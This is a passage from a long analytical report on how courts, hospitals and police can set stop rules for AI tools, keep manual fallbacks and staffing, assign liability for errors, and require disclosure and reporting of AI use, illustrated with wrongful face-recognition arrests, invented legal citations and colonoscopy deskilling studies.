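Any harm the restrictions did to policing is harder to measure. Corey Williams of the Associated Press reports that Detroit had 252 homicides in 2023, 203 in 2024 and 165 in 2025, so killings did not rise as the searches stopped. But homicides fell in many American cities in those years, and the share of crimes that police solved would be a better measure. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't calculate how many arrests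 or convictions it has lost.

BridgeDetroit lists no misidentification after Woodruff's. Thirty-seven searches in two years are too few to show that each search has become safer, but fewer searches put fewer people at risk. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomes the fall in searches but thinks there should be none. The settlement also required an audit of past cases in which police made an arrest or obtained a warrant after a face search. The department says it has finished the audit, but it had no summary to give BridgeDetroit.

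### Writing a stop rule

A stop rule sets in advance the result at which use of the tool will be suspended. Under one of Detroit's rules, if an outside police force that requests searches breaks the policy, the department must immediately suspend all of that force's requests until it complies. The rule specifies the trigger, the action and the condition for starting again, so nobody has to decide whether a breach is serious enough to justify suspension.

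A rule based on error rates needs the same parts, plus a named person to carry it out. For the scribe, a hospital could write: "If the weekly audit finds 10 or more drafts with a serious error, the patient safety officer switches the scribe off by the end of the next working day. It stays off until we know the cause and a new sample of 300 drafts meets the original limit." If an error by the scribe causes even one grave event, such as a patient receiving the wrong drug, the officer should suspend the scribe on the same terms without waiting for the audit.

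The hospital can add a second, lower limit that only starts an investigation. With 200 drafts a week, a limit of eight errors would cause a false alarm about once in 20 weeks. If the error rate doubled, errors would reach that limit in more than half of weeks. Investigating is less disruptive than switching the tool off, so the hospital can accept more false alarms.

Hossein Estiri, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, argues in *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (NAM Perspectives, 2026) that few institutions can say what level of performance would make them reassess a tool. He cites no survey for this, but the claim is plausible.

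Sunk cost is one reason tools are hard to stop. A hospital that has spent two years and a large budget on a tool will be reluctant to switch it off, even though the money is gone either way. Detroit had spent nearly $2.4 million on face recognition by 2022, and it took a lawsuit to bring in the strictest rules. The benefits of stopping are also harder to see than the drawbacks. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches but reversed the change within a month because forces complained about lost leads, while nobody could point to the people the higher threshold had spared.

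Many institutions also have no baseline. If nobody measured the error rate at the start, staff can't show that it has risen, and each bad week looks like an exception. A small pilot gives only a rough baseline. Six errors in 300 drafts is 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The hospital should therefore recalculate its limits after the first few months of audits.

The hardest case is a tool that nobody at the institution chose to use. For example, a vendor may add a summary feature to the records system in a routine update, and staff start using it the next morning. Without a pilot, the institution has no baseline, no limit and no one in charge of switching the feature off. The contract should require new AI features to arrive switched off, and the institution should test that it can turn each one off without losing the rest of the system.

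## Fallbacks for when the tool fails or is switched off

When a hospital switches off an ambient scribe, its doctors still have to write notes. People will hesitate to apply a stop rule if they don't know how the work will get done afterwards. A tool can also fail without being switched off, for example after a cyber-attack or because the vendor has closed.

### Four kinds of fallback

The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. If a tool can't handle a particular case, it can pass the case to a person. If the tool is down, staff return to a manual procedure. If an update caused the problem, the institution can restore the earlier version. If a wrong result has affected someone, the institution has to trace it and undo the consequences.

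| Fallback | Court | Hospital | Police force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool declines | A citation checker that can't find a case sends it to a clerk instead of marking it as invented | A scribe leaves a marked gap where it can't make out a drug's name | Face search software rejects a picture that is too small, and a detective looks for other leads |
| Staff work by hand | A qualified interpreter takes over from translation software | Two radiologists read every mammogram | Officers write reports from their notes and the video |
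| The earlier version returns | The court goes back to last month's transcription software | The hospital restores the previous sepsis model and its threshold | The force restores the old face search software and its threshold |
| Someone undoes the wrong result | The judge corrects the order, and the old one stays on the record, marked as replaced | The hospital corrects the note and contacts everyone who received it | A detective checks the person's alibi before any arrest; after a wrongful arrest, the force corrects its records |

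Letting the software decline cases helps only with those it scores as doubtful, so it won't stop a wrong face match with a high score. Someone also has to be free to handle the declined cases. If a tool checks 1,000 citations a week and declines 5% of them, a clerk has 50 to look up. A change in the format of filings could raise that to 40%, or 400 citations.

*Implementing AI in Healthcare*, a guide from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), advises hospitals to set up "clear rollback procedures or safety switches" before they launch a tool. Restoring an earlier version is quick, but the old software may not work on today's data. The first version of Toronto's kidney model failed on PNG images, so a hospital that went back to it would have the same problem again. The institution should run the old version on its saved test cases before relying on it. If the vendor hosts the software, the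 contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version available.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't correct the results the faulty version already produced. To find those results, the institution needs a record of which version produced each one.

### Undoing a wrong result

The best time to undo a wrong face match is before it leads to an arrest. Detectives who don't want to alert a suspect can often check an alibi without making contact. Angela Lipps's bank records and Kimberlee Williams's social media posts placed them in other states at the time of the crimes.

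After a wrongful arrest, the force should release the person, withdraw the warrant, correct the arrest record and ask prosecutors to close the case permanently. It should also warn every other force that received the lead. Detectives in three counties relied on the search that named Williams, so a correction in only one county could have left her at risk of arrest in the others.

Errors in medical notes spread in a similar way. By the time a doctor notices a false diagnosis, it may already be in a referral letter and an AI-written summary. The hospital has to correct those copies, find out whether anybody changed the patient's treatment because of the error, and tell the patient. It should then search for the same mistake in other notes written by that version of the AI scribe.

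When a court corrects a faulty document, it should keep the original on the docket rather than remove it, as the Mississippi judge did. People who have acted on an order may need the original to show what it required of them.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was an early statement of a right to a human alternative. Under its fifth principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and reach a person who can quickly fix a problem. If that person overturns a decision, the institution should also reverse the decision's consequences and correct it in every connected system. The human process should stay available for as long as the automated system is in use.

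The Blueprint describes a patient who couldn't get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system. A fallback therefore needs people who have the authority to overrule the tool and know that they have it.

The Blueprint was not binding and created no legal rights. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the public records of 15 federal departments and found limited evidence that it had directly affected them. It had more influence through a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how much of the Blueprint passed into that memorandum. Where practicable, agencies using AI that affected people's rights had to offer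 human review and a possible remedy. They also had to notify people harmed by a decision and maintain ways to opt out.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new version drops the notice and opt-out requirements but keeps remedies and appeals. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has an interest in its legacy, but she and Selbst support their account by comparing the texts.

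Removing the notice requirement weakens the right of appeal, because people are unlikely to challenge a tool if they don't know anyone used it. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so any duties of a city police force or a private hospital must come from other rules.

### Why fallbacks decay

A fallback that worked when the tool arrived may not work three years later. Experienced staff get less practice, and new staff may never have done the job without the tool. Managers cancel the subscription to the old software or give the room where staff used it to another department. Paper forms no longer match the current procedure. None of this causes trouble while the tool is running, so nobody has to fix it.

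The fallback may also depend on the system that has failed. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyber-attack on a general hospital, reports that staff lost their e-mail and contact lists because the hospital had stored them on its own computers. A list of people to call when the scribe fails should also be kept outside the software that runs the scribe.

Staff may also perform worse without the tool than they did before it arrived. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres then used the AI on some days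 and not on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

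| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, although the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, was surprised by the result and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

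### Did the Polish doctors lose skill?

The bottom row of the table gives reason for doubt, because even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, though this difference could be chance. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered both later rates.

Working conditions changed when Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, so they couldn't test this.

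Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months. They still got plenty of practice, since they did almost half of the colonoscopies without the AI after it arrived. A change of habit seems more plausible. Doctors used to the software pointing out growths may search less carefully when it is off. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

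A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
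|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. But the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. This is more reassuring for a hospital that abandons a tool for good than for one whose tool fails suddenly, because doctors will still have the habits they formed with it. The Norwegian doctors' performance could also have dipped in the first few weeks without this showing in the results.

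*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years and reports no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. But the study covered only one centre, and some of its authors had developed the software. As of October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* had found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence for permanent loss of skill is therefore weak, but a temporary drop in performance is plausible enough for a hospital to check for one.

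The Polish result also matters for pilots that switch a tool on and off between cases. If staff do worse than usual when it is off, the pilot will overstate the tool's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. A hospital can guard against it by also recording how staff performed before the pilot.

### How many readers the service needs

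Even if everyone keeps their skills, there may be too few people to do the work. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A service that needed 100 readers could therefore manage with 56. If it reduces its staff to 56 and the AI fails, it needs 100 again, or about 1.8 times as many as it has:

readers needed without the tool ÷ readers kept = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.8

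If the remaining readers are out of practice and take 10% longer over each scan, the service needs almost twice as many readers as it has.

The backlog can last much longer than the failure. The table assumes that scans arrive at a steady rate and that the AI helps clear the backlog once it is working again. The last column uses a 24-day failure because *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average hospital downtime after a successful cyber-attack at more than 24 days.

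| Readers kept | Scans read during the failure | Time to clear the backlog from a 1-day failure | Time to clear the backlog from a 24-day failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 56% | Never | Never |
| 62 | 62% | 3½ days | 12 weeks |
| 70 | 70% | About a day | 4 weeks |
| 78 | 78% | About half a day | 2 weeks |

A service with 56 readers has no spare time to catch up, even once the AI is working again. Keeping 70 readers still saves 30 of the 44 posts and lets the service recover from a long failure in about a month. Overtime or an agreement with a neighbouring hospital could provide some of this extra capacity, but a neighbour that uses the same AI may have the same failure on the same day.

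The service could also have one radiologist read each scan until the AI returns. That takes about half the work of double reading, so 56 readers could keep up, but they would miss the cancers that only a second reader spots. For routine screening, delaying the readings by a few days may be better. A patient with a suspected brain bleed can't wait, so a hospital should not cut its emergency readers to the number it needs when the AI is working.

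### Keeping a fallback working

A drill is the simplest way to find out whether a fallback still works. The institution switches the tool off for a few hours and records how long it takes to tell everyone, how many cases staff complete and how many mistakes they make. A drill at a quiet time reveals little about how staff would manage at a busy one. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, which summarises guidelines on failures of electronic health records (EHRs), recommends that drills cover different times and places and that every clinician take part.

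A planned shutdown can double as a drill. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that turned off its main information system for about 90 minutes, starting at 2 a.m. Staff used emergency programs to look up records and issue 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 19 minutes to carry out. The emergency programs worked, but the shutdown didn't test whether they could handle a full day's prescriptions.

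Courts and police forces can hold similar drills. A court could book interpreters for a morning of hearings that would normally use translation software. A police force could turn off its report-writing software for one shift a month. Each drill also gives the institution a current error rate for work done without the tool, which it needs to judge whether the tool is still an improvement.

Regular practice without the tool between drills may also help. The Decoder reports that experts responding to the Polish study called for regular practice and for monitoring doctors' performance. But the doctors in that study already worked without AI on many days, and their detection rate still fell. Practice alone may not be enough, so the hospital should track results from sessions without the tool and investigate if they get worse.

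Practising without AI should not deprive patients of a useful tool. Radiologists can read a scan without AI, record their answer and then look at the AI's result before anyone writes to the patient. If a screening service did this for one scan in 20, its total reading time would rise by about 4%.

The person responsible for switching the tool off under the stop rule needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and neither should need permission from whoever bought the tool. Both should switch it off during a drill, since an untested off switch may not work. DiMe also recommends on-call technical and clinical staff, who could help determine whether the tool is at fault.

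### Whether the cost is worth it

Hospitals already accept the cost of preparing for computer outages, which is a precedent for paying for drills and spare staff every year, though managers may object that the tool may hardly ever fail. The US government's 2025 safety guides for electronic records recommend that hospitals review their recovery plans every year and keep paper forms ready, according to the Texas Medical Association's *SAFER Guides Help Safeguard Practice Operations During EHR Downtime*. The guide on organisational responsibilities now also covers AI, according to the *SAFER Guides (2025)* page.

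Such outages are common enough to justify the preparation. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. More than half of the affected services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the figure is not a count of hospitals that stopped treating patients. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average cost of cyber-attacks that force hospitals onto their downtime procedures at $10 million, or roughly $400,000 a day.

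A hospital can add its AI tools to the outage plans and drills it already has, which should cost little. For these tools, the plan also has to start when audit results reach the stop rule's limit. Staff will notice if the records system goes down, but they may not notice that an update has made an AI scribe less accurate, because its notes still look neat.

Spare staff are the expensive part of a fallback, and many tools don't require them. An AI scribe saves a doctor only about a quarter of an hour a day, so most doctors could cope without it for a week. If gunshot sensors fail, police still receive 911 calls. But a mammography service may have cut its staff to match the workload reduced by AI, and it should subtract the cost of keeping readers in reserve from the savings.

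## Who answers for an error

A fallback can correct a wrong result, but someone still has to compensate those harmed and explain how the error happened. That could be the professional who relied on the tool, the institution that bought it or the vendor that sold it. So far, professionals have received most of the blame, though the consequences differ greatly for lawyers, judges and police officers.

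### Lawyers and judges

American courts can punish a lawyer for an invented citation without deciding anything about AI. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports the filing's arguments. That duty is the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the draft.

The penalties vary widely. In *Salyer v. Salyer*, a 2025 Kentucky appeal, a party cited two nonexistent cases. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that lists court orders on AI, the court asked for an explanation, was not fully satisfied with it, and criticised the party for failing to follow the rules on briefs. Other courts have gone much further:

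| Court's response | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism in the ruling | *Salyer* | The party |
| A fine | *Mata*, $5,000 | The lawyers and their firm |
| Refusal to pay for the work | The court-appointed lawyer in the Sixth Circuit | The lawyer |
| Removal from the case and a two-year ban | *Withers* | The lawyers, and clients who need new ones |

The High Court in London warned in June 2025 that the most serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. The following month Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three from a case, referred them to the state bar and made them show her order to their other clients.

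Some arithmetic supports her. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes an hour, which a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check loses money on average only if the chance of being fined is above 6% ($300 ÷ $5,000). As the tools invent fewer cases, that chance falls and the same fine deters less. This calculation leaves out the lawyer's reputation and the client's case, which are often worth more than the fine, and the Alabama penalty affects both.

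Judges face nothing comparable, because the rule on signatures covers only lawyers and parties, and American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but reviewers dismiss complaints that directly concern the merits of a decision. After the Mississippi order with invented parties and quotations, the appeals court reassigned the case and fined nobody. The usual remedy is an appeal, which the parties pay for.

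Most of this protection is justified, because a judge who feared a fine for an unpopular ruling would be less independent. But independence doesn't require secrecy about how a nonexistent case got into a ruling. A court could require any judge who withdraws a ruling over invented material to publish the cause. That would embarrass the judge somewhat and give other judges a chance to avoid the same mistake.

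### Detectives and the cities that employ them

In 2024 police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, got a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio could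 not show such a violation.

Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. So a detective can err first by not looking for other evidence and then by not telling the judge that there is none.

The ruling is a strong warning to detectives, but it came early in the case. A court deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes the claimant's account is true. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer relied on the match alone, and he denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow a single trial judge's ruling.

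The word "uncorroborated" also leaves a large gap. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. She sued, and in August 2025 she lost. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest and the ten hours in jail "troubling for many reasons". But the carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a photo line-up after the face search, and Levy ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds police need for an arrest. Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that her lawyer planned to appeal.

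A line-up built around a face match adds little evidence, but in Woodruff's case it helped defeat her claim. If courts accept such line-ups as corroboration, an officer could satisfy the Kentucky ruling without making a wrongful arrest much less likely. Detroit's rules now require more than such a line-up.

A Nevada judge ruled differently on immunity. In September 2023 the Peppermill casino in Reno stopped Jason Killinger, a lorry driver, because its software reported a "100% match" with a man banned for sleeping on the premises. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name. The police officer, Richard Jager, suspected that Killinger had conspired with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department. He phoned his sergeant and arrested Killinger on the sergeant's instructions. Fingerprints later cleared Killinger.

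Judge Miranda Du held that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest, but he still faces other claims, including malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. In March 2026 she let Killinger add the city to the suit, as Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reports. A city has no qualified immunity, but a claimant must show that the city's policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation.

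Reno may have made that easier. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the department had no facial recognition policy. Jager testified that its custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses as identification. He also said that the arrest needed corroboration and had none. The suit's allegation of thousands of similar unlawful arrests is unproven.

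In Florence, by contrast, department policy treated a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint. A written policy helps a city argue that the officer was at fault, while an officer can more easily blame the city if it had no policy. A policy protects the next person only if supervisors enforce it. The casino, which supplied the match, settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum.

Law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98% of the money that claimants recovered in police misconduct suits, so damages put more pressure on a city's budget than on the officer. Professional consequences might affect officers more, but they are not automatic. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) describes a Florida deputy who arrested an innocent man in a case involving facial recognition and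 is not on the list of unreliable officers.

### Doctors, hospitals and vendors

A doctor is negligent if their care falls below that of a reasonably careful doctor. AI makes this harder to judge, because a doctor can be at fault for following a wrong suggestion or for ignoring a right one.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found the bleed but the radiologist had rejected its finding.

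When participants judged short written scenarios, a tool that made the same mistake as the doctor did little to reduce the blame, and a tool that was right made the doctor look much worse. That gives doctors a reason to accept every alert, including the false ones. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame, so a hospital that records its tool's error rates may be able to use them to protect its doctors. A real jury, unlike these participants, would hear expert witnesses and argue about the verdict.

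In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Each group would have distinct duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors, in the association's view, should not have to prevent harm from AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. In its announcement, the AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

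Dividing responsibility among the vendor, the hospital and the doctor makes sense because each controls or knows something different. The vendor decides how to build and update the software and what to disclose about its errors. The hospital chooses the product, tests it locally and decides how much time doctors get to check its output. The doctor is the only one of the three who knows the patient.

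Contracts can undo any such division of liability. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one side agrees to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the vendor 40% responsible. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it pays the vendor's $400,000 as well as its own share. The vendor then has little financial reason to fix the fault. A hospital should refuse such a clause, or at least exclude errors it could not have detected.

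The AMA has an obvious interest in the outcome. In 2025 it told the federal government that it supports limits on doctors' liability for AI errors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes doctors seeking a liability shield while AI blurs the lines around negligence. The AMA's framework is also only a proposal, and *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) presents it as the association's view. But a speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, said doctors using AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though the same speaker wanted developers to disclose more.

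### What a signature should mean

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The phrase fits many of the people who check AI output in courts, hospitals and police stations. A hospital can buy an inaccurate AI scribe, give doctors half a minute to check each note and then blame whoever signed it. The vendor can point out that it told users in its instructions to verify everything. If the signer always takes the blame, neither the hospital nor the vendor has much reason to reduce errors.

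The argument for holding professionals responsible for AI errors in documents they sign is that others rely on their signatures. A judge trusts a brief, and a pharmacist a prescription, because a named person has vouched for it. If professionals could blame the software, they would have less reason to read what they sign, and the people harmed would have to seek redress from a vendor who never saw their case.

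Each argument is right about some errors. A useful test is whether a careful colleague would have caught the error in the time the institution allowed. Anyone can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, so the lawyer who signed the filing should answer for a case that doesn't. In the paediatric discharge trial, doctors missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. When most doctors miss the same thing, punishing one won't prevent the next error, and the hospital should answer for leaving the feature on. If an update introduced the fault and the vendor told nobody, the vendor should answer for it.

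Tests with planted errors would supply the evidence for this. But hospitals would have an incentive to avoid measuring their catch rate, because a patient's lawyer could use a poor result against them. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the failure to measure as a fault in itself.

New product liability rules in the European Union (EU) will make it easier to sue vendors over AI products sold from 9 December 2026. The rules treat software as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim from the maker without proving carelessness. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A patient who got the wrong drug might have a claim, but loss of liberty alone would not qualify, which excludes much of the harm from a wrongful arrest.

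### The duty to show that a tool works

All these remedies come after the harm. Another approach is to make whoever relies on a tool show beforehand that it works.

In August 2025 the body that drafts procedural rules for US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 of evidence. It concerned machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, where an expert giving the same opinion would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The judge could admit the output only if it met that standard too. The party would have to show that:

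- the output helps the judge or jury decide the case
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
- the system applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt. For a face match, the third and fourth conditions would mean giving the software's error rates at the threshold used and on pictures of similar quality.

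The US Justice Department opposed the proposal from the start. Some critics thought the existing rules already allowed judges to exclude unreliable output. Others feared that lawyers would read the rule as permission to offer machine evidence without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. The exemption for simple instruments also caused trouble because nobody had defined the term. In June 2026 the proposal went back for further study, so it is not in force.

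The fear about experts is the most serious objection. A vendor's report can describe a test, but nobody can question the report about why the test used better photographs than the police did. A revised rule could require the party to produce a witness who can explain the difference.

Even if the courts adopt it, the rule wouldn't cover most of the cases where AI has done harm. The federal rules of evidence don't apply to arrest and search warrants, bail or sentencing. The warrant for Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother jailed after a wrong match, was a state matter, but the rule wouldn't cover a federal warrant either. Osorio's charges never reached a trial. ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

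The EU's AI Act places duties on vendors and users before any dispute reaches court. The systems it classes as high-risk include face searches by police, many tools that help judges research or apply the law, and AI in many medical devices. Vendors must make these systems suitably accurate and robust, and design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. They must also warn users about the tendency to trust a machine too much.

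The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, but it doesn't require institutions to keep enough staff to do the work by hand. Institutions have to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if they have reason to think it is dangerous. The duty to suspend use resembles a stop rule, but the Act sets no numerical threshold, so each institution still has to choose one. For face recognition, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate.

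These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for police and court tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A buyer can put the same duties in a contract today.

Since April 2026, US federal agencies have had to meet similar requirements for what the government calls high-impact AI. Under the Trump administration's April 2025 memorandum, they must test a tool before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. The tool must also have a fail-safe where practicable. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

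### Telling judges and defendants

Nobody can challenge a tool without knowing that someone used it. After a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police sent shop video to a state intelligence group, which ran a face search with Clearview AI. The police then got a search warrant for the suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert. According to the ACLU of Ohio, civil liberties lawyers say the police hid their reliance on the face search when they applied for the warrant.

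The trial judge, Richard McMonagle, threw out the evidence from the search. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he found the warrant application misleading and likened the match to an anonymous informant's tip, which can't establish probable cause on its own. The state appealed.

Excluding evidence gives police a reason to be candid even if nobody sues. But it weakens the prosecution of a murder case, which hurts the victim's family, who had no part in writing the warrant application. It also doesn't help an innocent person, because the police find no evidence to exclude. Disclosure does much less harm. If police tell the judge that a lead came from a face search and list the other evidence, the judge can refuse the warrant before anyone is jailed.

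Defendants need more detail about a face-recognition search than the judge who signs a warrant. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, information about the software, its error rates and the other faces it had returned. A defence lawyer may find that one of those other people lived near the crime. These details are of little use after a guilty plea, so prosecutors should hand them over before they offer a deal.

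Some states now require police to disclose the use of AI in their reports. Since 2025 Utah has required a notice on reports written with generative AI and a statement from the officer that they checked the text. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires the department to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings it drew on.

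On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera, who had allegedly driven at over 100 miles an hour and smelled of alcohol. The trooper's statement ended with a notice that an AI product, Truleo, had helped to generate it and that the facts came solely from the officer. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, found he could not determine probable cause because he could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the allegations. Fenzel released Quidera, who then missed his trial date on 12 November.

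Fenzel's doubt was reasonable, but the result helped nobody. The notice gave him a reason to doubt but no way to resolve it. With the first draft and the recording, he could have seen which facts the trooper had supplied. The trooper could also have sworn to the main facts in a few sentences of their own. If other courts follow Fenzel without asking for either, police forces will learn that disclosing AI use loses cases, and those with no legal duty to disclose it will be tempted not to.

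### Reporting errors

Disclosure in one case doesn't warn anyone else who uses the same tool. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, learned of the bias in police face search software more than a year after police chiefs did. Until then, it could not ask which threshold the police used or whether the bias had harmed anyone.

A legal duty to report might not have helped. British data law requires organisations to tell the regulator about many security breaches within 72 hours, but wrongly matching more Black women than white men is not a security breach. A regulator that wants biased results reported has to ask for them explicitly, for example by requiring police forces to send it every accuracy test within a month.

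The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone died. American hospitals already have to report deaths that a medical device may have caused. Most ambient scribes don't count as devices, so a wrong drug in a note may never be reported to a regulator.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that works on patient safety, has begun gathering reports of AI errors in care. Like the database of invented citations, these voluntary reports can't give an error rate, but they can show, for example, that five hospitals have had the same fault since the same update, which none of them could discover alone. To make such patterns detectable, each report has to include the product, the version and the original draft.

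People will also report fewer errors if they expect punishment. American aviation regulators spare pilots a penalty for many unintentional violations if they report them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. A hospital could similarly agree not to discipline a doctor for signing a note that contained an AI scribe's error, if the doctor reports the error soon after noticing it. The patient would keep the right to compensation, and a doctor who knew the note was false when signing it would not be protected.
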